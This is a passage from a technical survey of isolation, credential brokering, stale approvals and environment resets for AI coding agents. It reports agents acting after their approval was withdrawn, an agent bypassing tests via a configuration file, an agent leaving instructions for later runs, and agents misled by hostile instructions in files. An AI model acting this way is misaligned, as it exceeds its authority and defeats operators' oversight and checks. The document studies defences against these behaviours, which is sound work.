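The broker holds credentials that would otherwise be spread over many environments, so an attacker who takes over a shared broker may get everyone's keys, rather than just the key inside one environment. The broker also reads the decrypted traffic to the services it handles, which for the repair can include the private code.

Supporters reply that a broker is a small program that one team can inspect and fuzz, whereas nobody can inspect everything an agent might install. This is fair, but fuzzing Tracekit Box showed how much can go wrong even in a small program. Operators can also limit the loss by giving the broker short-lived tokens and running a separate proxy for each environment.

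The broker's location also matters. Infisical warns that its proxy holds real credentials on the same machine as the agent, so an operating-system sandbox has to stop the agent from reading the proxy's files and from reaching the network without going through the proxy. Tracekit Box puts a microVM between the agent and the credentials, but the current version runs Firecracker without its jailer, an extra layer that confines Firecracker on the host. An attacker who escaped from the microVM would be on the machine that holds the secrets.

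### Connections that a broker can't change

Substitution works when the client sends the secret itself in a place where the broker can find it. Some services instead expect the client to sign each request with the secret. A signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so the broker has to sign the request itself.

Tracekit Box handles only HTTP and HTTPS, so an agent can't use SSH and has to connect to Git servers over HTTPS. On hosts with a secret of their own, the proxy refuses WebSocket connections, which stay open for messages in both directions. Programs that accept only one certificate, a practice called pinning, reject the proxy's certificate and fail. An operator who can't avoid such a program can put a short-lived token inside the environment for that one service, or let software on the host do that part of the job.

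### Knowing in advance what a task needs

To set a narrow scope, someone has to predict what access the task will need. Suppose the failing test depends on a package in the company's private registry, and nobody knew this when they set up the repair. The agent doesn't have permission to read the registry, so the task stops. If this happens often, operators will grant broader access at the start to avoid the interruptions.

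Surapani and colleagues propose deciding whether to grant access at each call instead. When the agent asks to read the registry, for example, the system issues a credential for that request if the user's authority and the operator's policy allow it. Nobody has to list every step beforehand, but the policy still has to cover unexpected requests. Ordinary permissions also fit tasks poorly. A permission to read files doesn't specify which files the repair needs, what the agent may do with them or when the job is finished. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing such limits in a form services can enforce.

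When no rule covers a request, current systems tend to ask a person. Tracekit Box holds a connection to an unlisted host for up to two minutes while someone on the host machine decides whether to allow it. If Azure SRE Agent's own identity lacks a permission, the user can approve the operation, which then runs with the user's credentials. A developer who has time to read the request may catch a theft, but one who is used to approving twenty requests a day could easily approve it.

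## Does a trust assessment still hold when the agent acts?

An operator assesses trust at one moment and relies on the result later. In the repair example, the control plane might approve the job at 10:00 and the agent might push its branch at 10:20. The times here are only an example, but the order follows the scheme of Huang and colleagues:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The control plane checks the agent's trust score and the developer's write access, and approves the repair |
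| 10:01 | The environment is ready, and the agent receives a credential for one repository |
| 10:03 | The agent reads a file that contains a hostile instruction |
| 10:08 | The company withdraws the developer's write access |
| 10:12 | A colleague asks the agent to change the release script as well |
| 10:20 | The agent pushes the branch |

The control plane was right to approve the task at 10:00, but by 10:20 its approval could be wrong for any of three reasons. First, the operator's monitoring may react to the hostile instruction but finish reassessing only after the agent has acted. Second, the developer may have lost write access, which makes the evidence out of date. Third, the task may have changed, because the approval covered a failing test and the branch now also alters the release script. A faster assessment helps only in the first case. The second requires another check of the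 evidence, and the third requires a new approval.

### Checks that go out of date

Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on the result. In the classic example, a program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one before the program opens it. With agents, the gap between check and action is often several seconds, because the model has to process the result of the check and generate its next step.

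Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study the problem in AI agents. They took 66 office tasks from an existing benchmark and found that 56 gave an attacker an opportunity, though not necessarily a successful attack, because they included a step that relied on an earlier reading still being true. An automatic detector found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences. Merging the reading and the step that relied on it into one operation worked better and cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all their defences together, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%.

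*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, lists only two papers on whether a trust assessment still holds when the agent acts. One of them, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten browser agents on 14 web pages that changed while the agent was planning. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked. All ten agents failed at least some of the cases.

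Jiang and colleagues tried two defences on one of the agents. A warning in its instructions made no difference. A program that recorded changes to the page and checked for them just before each click prevented every failure in ten runs of each case. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the gap between checking the page and clicking from about 10 seconds to 0.13. Some gap remained because browsers can't check and click in a single operation.

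Prices and web pages are facts about the outside world. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested changes to the approval itself, which are closer to an outdated trust assessment. The instructions told five models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how often the models finished the task anyway, without authority:

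| Model | No signal of the change | Automatic notice | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. A notice made a large difference to the three strongest models, but the status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and no other model did in more than half. Some failures without a signal were unavoidable because the agent had no way to discover the change.

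Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments closely resembles the repair. The task was to fix real past bugs in a Python library and then publish the fix, but the experiment withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read that permission. When the publishing service checked only that the repository was unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs, and every fix passed its tests. When the service also checked the permission as part of the write, none of them did, and in 11 of the 12 runs they published to a test area instead, which their instructions allowed.

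### Up to 100 decisions on an old score

Huang and colleagues give times of 5 to 20 milliseconds for an access decision and 100 to 500 milliseconds for a behavioural assessment. If the system keeps making decisions one after another while an assessment runs, it would make between 5 (100 ÷ 20) and 100 (500 ÷ 5) of them using the old score.

The paper describes no test behind these figures and names no hardware, sample or workload. Elsewhere it states that behavioural checks will take under 5 milliseconds, but this apparently covers only the comparison of behavioural fingerprints. The prototype uses Gemini to score agents, but the paper gives no timings for it. If a call to Gemini took two seconds, the range would be 100 to 400 decisions.

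The delay in updating the trust score matters most for programs that the agent starts. An agent that consults its model before every action won't make 100 decisions in half a second. In Lilienthal and Hong's tests, the average gap between two tool calls was more than three times the longest assessment, so the new score would usually arrive before the next action. But a script runs without consulting the model between requests. If a misled agent starts one that downloads private files one after another, the script could make all 100 requests before the score changes.

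These counts begin only when an assessment begins. The paper doesn't specify how often the system assesses behaviour, but if it did so once a minute, 3,000 to 12,000 consecutive decisions could fit between two assessments. Recomputing the score takes 1 to 5 milliseconds, according to the paper, so a score could be almost new while its behavioural evidence is a minute old.

The scheme also lowers scores over time, by the formula

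$$T(t + \Delta t) = T(t)\,e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$$

where λ sets the speed of the decay. The paper gives no value for λ, and it's hard to find one that suits a coding agent. For a score of 0.9 to fall below the sample threshold of 0.8 during a 20-minute repair, it would have to halve in just under two hours. An agent that then sat idle for eight hours overnight would return with a score of about 0.05. A slower decay would avoid this but would barely affect the score during a single task.

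### Warm pools and attestation

An environment in a warm pool passes its checks before anyone knows what it will be used for. Suppose the operator scans an image for known flaws, starts an environment from it at 09:00, and assigns that environment to the repair at 14:00. Someone may have published a new flaw since the scan. Even if nobody has, the scan didn't check whether this task should have access to this repository.

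Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates two requirements for evidence. It must be valid, meaning that nobody has withdrawn it and it hasn't expired, and it must apply to the current situation. A scan run in the morning might be valid all day and still not apply to a task that needs an open network connection.

An operator can therefore check the image when the pool starts, then wait until a task claims the environment to decide on code, network access and credentials. At that point, the operator can also compare the image with the latest list of known flaws. These later checks make the pool slower. Agent Sandbox advertises assignment in milliseconds, so a behavioural assessment could take longer than the assignment itself.

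Attestation has a similar weakness. The nonce proves that the hardware signed the report recently, but the measurements inside it may date from when the machine started. If a machine started at 09:00, a report signed at 14:00 could still contain the 09:00 measurements and miss a malicious package that an agent had installed in between. Measuring again would help only if the new measurement covered whatever the agent had changed, and a coding agent changes files all the time.

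### What it costs to be more current

The operator can make each action wait for a new assessment. At the stated 100 to 500 milliseconds per assessment, a repair with 40 tool calls would take 4 to 20 seconds longer, which is easy to accept in a 20-minute job. But if the tests open 10,000 files, assessing each one would add 17 to 83 minutes. Waiting is practical for tool calls and outgoing requests, but not for everything a program does.

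The operator can also give the agent minimal access until the result arrives. The control plane can start the machine and install public packages while the assessment runs, then add the private repository. This adds almost no time if building the environment takes tens of seconds anyway. In a warm pool, the environments are already built, so waiting for the assessment would delay the task. The method also protects only the start of the task, because the operator can't take the code back if the agent's score falls later.

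Rechecking before each important action catches changes made since the assessment, but not those made between the recheck and the action. Santos-Grueiro tested an ordinary recheck in a system where one service held the approvals and another held the data. The recheck caught every withdrawal of approval made before it ran and missed every one made between the check and the write. To prevent such misses, the check and the write have to happen in one indivisible step, called an atomic operation.

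An atomic recheck also has to cover the right facts. According to *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), software that looked only for cancelled permissions passed every cancellation test but failed every test in which the state that the approval referred to had changed. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits from a shared budget of 10. Two agents each ask to spend one more at the same moment, both checks pass, and the team ends up spending 11. Asking a person for approval lengthens the gap between the check and the spending, so the system has to check the budget again when the person answers.

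An operator who runs the Git server can build the check into the push, as in Santos-Grueiro's test server, but an operator who uses GitHub can't. *Matoi* (2026), a system that reuses earlier evidence only while it still applies, checks authority just before sending a request to GitHub. If somebody withdraws the authority a moment later, the system can't take the request back.

When the approval and the data belong to different services, Santos-Grueiro's design uses a reservation, a permit for one exact change that works once and expires quickly. Checking the approval, issuing the reservation and making the write took about 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. Withdrawing the approval after the reservation has been issued doesn't stop the write, so a shorter life is safer. But if the life is too short, sound work fails:

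| Set-up, with 16 workers writing to separate targets | Life of the reservation | Writes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, all workers in one process | 100 ms | Almost none |
| Desktop, all workers in one process | 1 second | About 99% |
| Cloud machines, one process per worker | 100 ms | 96–97% |
| Cloud machines, one process per worker | 300 ms | Nearly 100% |

The desktop workers failed when reservations expired after 100 milliseconds, because their own program typically took 342 milliseconds to use one. An operator therefore has to measure its own delays before choosing an expiry time.

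None of these rechecks helps if the approval was too vague. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security flaws in three agent products, 13 of them in one product. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as using arguments it hadn't displayed, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something had changed, for example because somebody rewrote an approved script.

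*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to one exact result, the state at the time and a single use. For the repair, the approval would name the finished commit, so it would not cover a release script that the agent changed afterwards. However, nobody could give that approval at 10:00, because the commit won't exist until 10:20.

### ZeroGate: approving an action before it is due

Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, describes a gate that checks an earlier approval just before an action. Wang took the idea partly from Japanese railway ticket gates, which process a card locally and exchange data with a central server later. The design separates three times that operators may confuse:

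1. At preparation, a reviewing service examines one exact action and signs a short-lived pass. The pass contains a hash of the data and the destination. It also records the versions of the policy and other relevant facts, and a nonce.
2. At admission, the gate reconstructs the action from the request that is about to leave and compares it with the pass. It checks the expiry time and compares the recorded versions with its own copy. It then marks the nonce as used and stores a receipt, all in one database transaction.
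3. At execution, the request goes to the outside service, which may still fail or refuse it.

A changed file needs a new pass, even if the change seems harmless. If the policy version has changed, the gate sends the action back for review. During testing, Wang found a time-of-check error in the gate. The gate read the clock before waiting for access to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. Wang moved the clock reading to after the wait and repeated the cloud and fault tests.

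The cloud test made 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure storage. Half used a pass obtained only when a worker was ready to act, and half used one obtained in advance as part of a batch. Each combination of method and number of workers had five trials of 160 writes. All the writes succeeded, and the stored files matched the approved ones.

| Simultaneous workers | Final step, pass on demand | Final step, pass in advance | Whole job, pass on demand | Whole job, pass in advance |
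|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Preparing passes in advance made the final step faster but the whole job slower, mostly because passes waited for the rest of their batch. With one worker, it cut the 95th-percentile time for the final step by about 14 milliseconds but added about 4.2 seconds to the average time for the whole job. The tradeoff is awkward because preparing passes in advance also means relying on older approvals, which may be outdated. It makes more sense when the job has to wait anyway. In the repair, for example, the control plane could obtain a pass for the finished commit while the tests run one last time.

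Wang also tested simultaneous requests and crashes. When eight processes presented the same pass at once, the gate admitted only one. When a process crashed between admission and execution, the pass was used up although nothing had been written. A retry at the gate failed, so the test software had to recover the job from a saved copy of the request. Single use prevents duplicates, but the operator needs a plan for recovering interrupted jobs. The protection also works only within one database, so two regional gates with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass.

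In a separate test of the rules, the complete gate allowed none of the 1,360 requests it should have refused. A version without the freshness checks allowed 240 of them. Wang wrote both the requests and the correct answers, so the 240 doesn't measure how often outdated approvals cause trouble in practice.

The main limitation is that the gate compares a pass with its own stored copy of the facts, and nothing updates that copy automatically. Suppose the reviewing service signs a pass at 10:07 and the company withdraws the developer's access at 10:08. The gate would still admit the push at 10:10 unless somebody had updated its records. The passes used in the tests lasted five minutes, which limits the exposure but doesn't remove it. Wang acknowledges that the design doesn't establish whether the facts are current.

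### How much delay is tolerable

That depends on the action, and *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) applies different rules to different kinds. If permission to read has lapsed, the system rejects the result. For a local draft, only the facts it depends on have to be current. For a reversible write to shared data, the agent must start again from current data if any version is outdated. These rules seem sensible, but they don't set a time limit in milliseconds or minutes.

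To set a number, an operator would first need to know how often the relevant facts change. If changes happen at random at an average rate *r*, the chance that an approval of age *d* is out of date is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rd}$$

Suppose an agent's permissions change once a day on average. An approval that is half a second old would be wrong for about 1 in 170,000 actions, and one that is 20 minutes old would be wrong for about 1 in 72. The operator could accept a 20-minute-old approval for saving a draft but not for publishing a release.

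The formula fails for attacks, because an attacker doesn't act at random. A hostile instruction takes effect just after the agent reads it, when the last assessment is already out of date. Researchers should test this case by planting known attacks and recording when the agent reads the instruction and when its score falls far enough to block the next action. They should also count what the agent does between those times, with separate counts for reads, local changes, pushes and messages to outsiders. Huang and colleagues report no such measurement.

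The operator also needs to know the full delay from request to completed action, including time in queues, which ZeroGate's final-step figures leave out. Wang recommends that a trial measure this delay at the 95th and 99th percentiles, along with wrongly allowed actions and passes that expire unused. Averages would hide the slow cases, in which approvals are oldest. For an action that nobody can undo, such as sending private code to an outside address, even a short delay may be too long if a script can finish the transfer within it. The operator would then have to hold the request until a new assessment arrives.

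## Is a reset or copied environment as clean as a new one?

To reuse the environment for another task after the agent finishes its repair, the operator first has to undo everything the repair changed, including changes nobody knows about. Dong and colleagues report that two coding-agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the repository inside the sandbox with Git. That restores the project's files, but Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sandman* that Git's reset and clean commands do not restore the whole environment. Sandman is Amazon's service for creating sandboxes to train coding agents, and it made 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks.

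Leftovers from the repair could remain in at least six places:

| Place | Example | A reset that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Files outside the repository | An altered start-up file in the home directory | Resetting the repository with Git |
| Memory of a running program | A test server that still holds the first customer's code | Restoring only the files |
| Background processes | A script that waits for the next task's credentials | Restoring only the files |
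| Open connections | A database login that a running program keeps open | Restoring only the files |
| Caches | Login cookies in a browser that several agents share | Deleting the agent's own files |
| Kernel objects | A changed firewall rule or network route | Killing processes and deleting files |

TenonAgent (Zhang and colleagues) rebuilds the sandbox and avoids most of this search by confining lasting changes to named directories. An attacker inside one sandbox can then reach the next only through those directories or something outside the sandbox.

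### Warm containers and the temporary directory

The problem is older than AI agents. In serverless computing, a customer uploads a small program, called a function, and the cloud provider runs it whenever a request arrives. *Serverless Computing* (Marin, Perino and Di Pietro, 2021) explains that the original proposal was to use a new container for every request. But many functions finish so quickly that starting the container could take as long as running the function, and customers don't pay for that time. So providers began keeping containers "warm" and reusing them for later requests to the same function.

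A warm container restores most of its files after each request but keeps a small writable directory, `/tmp`, so that requests can share data. An attacker who takes over the function once can leave a program there that remains during later requests. Marin and colleagues rate long-lasting attacks as less feasible in serverless computing than in older designs, but a warm container removes much of that advantage.

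They suggest turning off reuse for sensitive functions, or making `/tmp` as small as possible and inspecting it after each request. Inspection is difficult because the provider has to distinguish malicious files from those the application needs. An operator who keeps a coding agent's workspace has the same problem with far more files.

### Restoring memory and files

Alzayat, Mace and colleagues (2022), in *Groundhog*, tried to make warm containers safe without losing their speed. They were worried about bugs that make a function keep some of Alice's data in memory and include it in its answer to Bob. Groundhog prevents this by returning the function's process to a saved state after every request:

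1. Groundhog starts the function and sends it a dummy request, so that it loads its libraries. No customer data has arrived yet.
2. It saves the process's memory, memory layout and processor registers.
3. While the function handles a real request, the Linux kernel marks each page, or small block, of memory that changes.
4. After the function answers, Groundhog restores the marked pages, the layout and the registers. It holds back the next request until it has finished.

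The tests used 58 functions written in Python, C and Node.js. The median function changed only 3.3% of its memory pages, so restoring them took a median of 3.7 milliseconds. Requests took longer than with ordinary reuse, by 1.5% at the median and 54% in the worst case. Under heavy load, throughput fell by a median of 2.5%, but by 49.6% at the 95th percentile.

These tests measured overhead, so the security claim rests on the design. That design is convincing if the kernel marks every changed page, which it may not always do. Alzayat and colleagues found a bug in Linux 5.6 that made the marking inaccurate, and it was fixed in 5.12. If that bug left a changed page unmarked, Groundhog would have failed to restore it.

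Groundhog is also designed for much simpler programs than a coding agent. It doesn't let functions open arbitrary network connections or files, and it restores the process but not the disk. Its manager runs in the same container as the function and gives the function fewer privileges than its own. A coding agent with administrator rights in its container might be able to interfere with the manager.

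*TRENV-X* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further by passing a used environment to a completely different function. When a function finishes, TrEnv-X kills its processes, cuts its connections and deletes the files it changed. It can find those files easily because the container writes every change to a separate layer on top of its original files. TrEnv-X then attaches the next function's files and a new copy of its saved memory. The handover typically takes less than 10 milliseconds, whereas creating only the network part of a new container takes between 80 milliseconds and 10 seconds. A version for AI agents in microVMs used up to 61% less memory than E2B.

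To save that time, TrEnv-X keeps the container's network settings, including its firewall rules, routing tables and counts of bytes received. Huang and colleagues, who designed it, consider this safe because none of the functions they tested changes those settings. They say functions that do change them should get a new network environment. Keeping the settings is reasonable for a function that resizes images, but a coding agent with permission to change them could alter a route so that the next task's traffic passes through an attacker's server. That might leak the next task's data, though not the first task's.

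The paper also acknowledges several limits, including one that affects shared browsers. TrEnv-X lets several agents, for example ten, share a browser to save memory. Each agent has its own tabs, but the agents may share cookies, which often serve as proof of login, so one agent could use another's account. The current design assumes that these agents don't handle sensitive data, and the paper suggests separating their tabs with a feature like Firefox's containers.

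The experiments measured TrEnv-X's speed and memory use. They didn't include an attempt to recover anything from a cleaned environment.

### Resetting an application while it runs

Agents that use websites and desktop programs need large applications, which are slow to restart. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lets many environments share one running application. Each environment has a private "state capsule" for its database changes, files, browser profile and caches. To reset an environment, CUA-Sandbox replaces the capsule and leaves the application running.

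The replacement has to happen all at once, or an agent could see a new database alongside old files. CUA-Sandbox first stops accepting requests for that environment and waits for unfinished ones to end. It then prepares the new capsule, checks that every part is ready, and switches to it in a single step. In 100 stress trials, no request encountered a mixture of old and new parts. Without the waiting and the single switch, a mixture appeared in all 100 trials.

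With eight environments running at once on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of visual web tasks, preparation time fell from 10.4 to 0.5 seconds, throughput rose by a factor of 6.2, and memory use per environment fell by a factor of 9.2.

The researchers also compared agents' success in CUA-Sandbox and in ordinary Docker environments, using four models on three benchmarks. CUA-Sandbox scored higher in all 12 comparisons, usually by a few percentage points but once by 10 (34.39% against 24.40%). They present this as evidence that sharing preserves performance. But if the two were equivalent, each should have scored higher about equally often. The environments probably differed in some way, and faster responses might explain the pattern.

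Success rates also can't reveal most leaks, because an agent may finish its task correctly while another environment's data is within reach. The separation depends on the system's builders listing everything a task can change. CUA-Sandbox makes private copies of unlisted files as a precaution, but a value in the shared application's memory could be harder to catch. The paper's test of the parts outside the database used a task that only read data, so it measured their overhead but not their isolation. Yan and colleagues say that isolation needs further testing with more varied changes.

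### Checking a used environment before reuse

Sandman compares a used environment with a record of its original state. The agent works in one sandbox, and the service tests the resulting patch in another, which is new by default. A clean test sandbox matters because the test result is the model's reward in training. An earlier agent had used a test configuration file to bypass the tests, and similar tampering in a reused sandbox could change the next patch's score.

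If operators choose to reuse the testing sandboxes, Sandman records each sandbox's repository, installed packages, system and home directories, environment variables, time zone and running processes when it creates the sandbox. After each test, it either restores them or deletes the sandbox. It uses each sandbox at most eight times, and retires it early if a result contradicts an earlier one.

The list contains what earlier tests were seen to change, so an attacker's best chance is to change something not on it. Contradictory results are a useful warning, but they can have other causes. In Sandman's own checks, 15 of 500 reference patches passed under some conditions and failed under others, 11 of them when the network was blocked.

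### Copies that are too much alike

Leftover data makes a reset environment different from a new one. Environments copied from the same snapshot can also share values that should be unique.

Programs usually get random numbers from a generator that calculates a long sequence from an unpredictable seed. The same internal state always gives the same sequence, and a memory snapshot contains that state. If an operator starts two environments from one snapshot, a program in each may produce the same "random" password. Someone who controls one environment can read the password there and use it in the other.

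*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes further consequences. Two machines may give different records the same identifier, so that one record overwrites the other or the machines' logs get mixed up. Some common encryption methods need a number that never repeats with the same key, and a repeat breaks their security. Researchers had already used repeated snapshots to attack TLS 1.0, an old version of the protocol that protects web connections.

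Giving the operating system new randomness after a restore doesn't fully solve this, because many programs run their own generators and ask the system for a seed only occasionally. Those generators need a signal that the machine is now a copy. The repair works like this:

1. When the virtual machine manager restores or copies a machine, it changes a generation identifier that programs inside can read.
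2. Before producing a value, the random number generator compares the identifier with the one it last saw.
3. If the identifier has changed, the generator gets a new seed from the kernel or the processor.

Microsoft introduced such an identifier in 2012. Brooker and colleagues, who work at AWS, proposed a Linux version that also lets the control plane hold back work until every program watching the identifier has responded. They also proposed letting programs mark memory for the kernel to erase when a machine is suspended. If a random number generator finds its marked memory empty, it must get a new seed. Programs can also keep passwords out of the snapshot by storing them in marked memory.

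Getting a new seed from the kernel took 11 microseconds in their tests. Restoring a Firecracker snapshot takes about 4 milliseconds at best, so reseeding one generator would add roughly 0.3% to that time.

Reseeding can't change a value that already exists. If a program generates a password before the snapshot and uses it afterward, every copy has the same password. Serverless platforms can reduce this risk by taking the snapshot when no request is in progress, but the copies will still share any such value that the program has stored for later.

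Copies also share their memory layout. Operating systems normally place the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, because many attacks depend on knowing where something is. An attacker who works out the addresses in one copy knows them in all the others. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues, 2021) suggests periodically making a new snapshot or rearranging the memory while loading it. TrEnv-X has the same weakness, and its designers point out that every system that restores or copies processes shares it.

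### What current platforms do

To keep copies of Lambda MicroVMs unique, AWS relies partly on customers to create secrets in the start-up routine and not during the build. Even if a customer follows this advice, a library could generate a value during the build without the customer's knowledge, and every copy would share it.

Providers also have to decide whether different customers' snapshots may share data. *SnapShare* (Kondrashov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless service, doesn't allow this. Sharing would save space, since many snapshots contain the same operating system files, but it would let an attacker test guesses about another customer's data. The attacker puts a guess, such as a possible key, into their own snapshot and measures how long that part takes to load. If it loads quickly, someone else's snapshot has probably brought the same data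 into the host's cache. Deleting the victim's environment wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the cache is outside that environment.

SnapShare would share only memory pages that exactly match content approved by the provider, such as a standard operating system image. In tests, this reduced storage by 39% and cache size by 38% compared with a system that shared nothing. Sharing everything would have saved only slightly more. An attacker can still discover that someone uses an approved image, and the provider has to consider that disclosure harmless.

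### Inheriting another agent's unfinished work

Leftovers can harm a task even if they contain no secrets and nobody planted them. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how coding agents perform when they inherit earlier work that looks finished but isn't.

The researchers first had three models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families, attempt tasks from two existing benchmarks. DeepSWE consists of long programming tasks in code repositories, and Terminal-Bench consists of tasks on a whole machine. They kept the attempts that a model had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. After human review, they had 198 inherited states from 111 tasks. Some of the Terminal-Bench states included installed software and running programs.

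Five other models then attempted the same tasks, once from a clean start and once from each inherited state. They received the original request but no information about the earlier attempt.

| Model | DeepSWE, clean start | DeepSWE, inherited work | Terminal-Bench, clean start | Terminal-Bench, inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
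| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |

Every model did worse with inherited work than from a clean start, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, even though the median inherited state in DeepSWE already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The models looked at the earlier changes but mostly accepted them. In 59–88% of the failed DeepSWE attempts, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the same models passed most of those tests from a clean start. No model discarded the inherited changes and started again. In one case, Gemini inspected the work, ran the project's own tests and submitted it without changing a file. From a clean start, it had passed all 11 of the hidden tests that the inherited work failed.

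Li and colleagues excluded successful attempts, so the size of the effect applies only to failed work. An agent that inherits a correct fix would presumably do better than one starting from nothing. The study also covers only repeated attempts at one task, so it doesn't show how much leftovers from an unrelated task would matter.

This problem needs a different remedy from a leak of secrets. If the repair fails and the developer asks another agent to try again, even perfect isolation between customers wouldn't help, because both attempts belong to the same developer. A new environment wouldn't help either if it starts from the branch that the first agent pushed. The developer would have to start from the original branch or tell the second agent that the first attempt failed. Conversely, a reset could leave another customer's password in memory without affecting the next agent's success rate.

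### How to test a reset

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, provide a good template for the missing test. They replayed pairs of runs with fixed actions, so a model's unpredictability couldn't affect the results. Run A asked a service to write a value, sometimes after a short delay, and run B then used the service. Each run had new task files, but when both used the same stored value in the service, A changed B's result in 150 of 200 pairs, all of them with a delayed write. This never happened when each run had separate storage, or when the researchers waited for A's write to finish, restored the value and checked it before starting B. If a reset doesn't wait for pending writes, it may restore the correct value, but a late write can then change it.

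B's result didn't change in either of two controls, one where A wrote nothing and one where B ran before A, so A's write must have caused the effect. The delays were artificial, and the 150 isn't a measure of how often this happens in practice. But Casheekar and Tangirala also cite a UK AI Security Institute report in which one agent left instructions and files that agents in later test runs found and used.

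An operator could apply the same design to a whole environment. The first task would leave a recognisable marker in each of the six places in the table above and start a process that writes another marker later. After the reset, a second task would search for them and record its network settings and some random values. For comparison, the operator would repeat the search in a new environment and after a first task that left nothing. The operator should then replace the fixed script with a capable agent instructed to get a message to its successor by any means.

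Testing whether a reset is reliable would take many repetitions. If 100 resets in a row show no leak, the true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation covers only random failures, and an attacker would look for anything the reset misses.

None of the four systems has passed a test like this against a malicious agent. Their evidence covers narrower cases:

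| Reset | What the evidence covers | First task that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Groundhog | Accidental leaks through a process's memory, by argument from the design | A hostile function that tries to hide data from the kernel's marking |
| TrEnv-X | Leftover files and memory from functions that don't change network settings, by argument from the design | An agent that changes routes and firewall rules |
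| CUA-Sandbox | Requests that arrive during a reset, in 100 trials | An agent that changes something missing from the list |
| Sandman's optional reuse | Changes to the recorded parts of the environment | A patch that alters something outside the record |

A reset is most likely to be as clean as a new environment if it restores an entire microVM from a snapshot taken before any task used it. This replaces the guest's kernel, memory, processes and disk together, so the operator doesn't have to list what the agent changed. Lambda MicroVMs also creates new environments from snapshots, so a complete restore from the same snapshot should give the same result, as long as the copy gets new random seeds. To affect the next task, an attacker would then have to leave something outside the microVM, such as in the host, a shared cache or an outside service, and a new environment would be equally exposed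 to it.

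## Does stopping an environment end its work and its access?

A control plane can list the repair's environment as stopped while the agent's GitHub token still works. The word "stopped" can refer to four different events, which may happen minutes or hours apart:

| Event | In the repair | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The control plane records an end | The session's status changes to "stopped" | The agent, if its machine didn't shut down |
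| The processes cease | The microVM shuts down | A thief's copy of the GitHub token |
| The credentials stop working | GitHub refuses the token | An automated build that the push started |
| Work begun elsewhere finishes | The build ends | Anything that the build itself started |

An operator who has seen one of these events can't infer that the others have happened. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains the limits of the usual signals. When a service acknowledges a cancellation, it has only accepted the request or tried to act on it. A process that exits may leave jobs and credentials elsewhere. Revoking a token doesn't cancel other credentials derived from it, or a job that a service has already accepted.

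### What AgentCore means by "stopped"

AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* lists three states for a session in AgentCore Runtime. A session is active while it handles a request, runs a command or does background work, and idle while it waits for the next request. It is stopped once the service has terminated its microVM. This happens when the session reaches a default limit (15 idle minutes or eight hours in total), when the application requests it, or when a health check fails. AWS's *microVMs* calls this state "terminated".

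Neither word means that the session is over, because the next request with the same session ID gets a new microVM, which can run for another eight hours. The ID remains valid until the customer deletes the agent's whole runtime. The eight-hour limit therefore applies to each microVM, and one session can use any number of them in turn. According to AWS's *StopCodeInterpreterSession*, however, nobody can restart a stopped session in AgentCore's code interpreter, a separate tool for running code.

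Customers can set both the idle and lifetime limits, from one minute to eight hours for microVMs and up to 14 days for long-lived machines. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* explains that each new request resets the idle timer but not the lifetime timer, and that termination can take up to 15 seconds. A running session keeps using the code it started with, so a customer who fixes a dangerous bug in an agent also has to stop the running sessions, or some may use the old code for hours.

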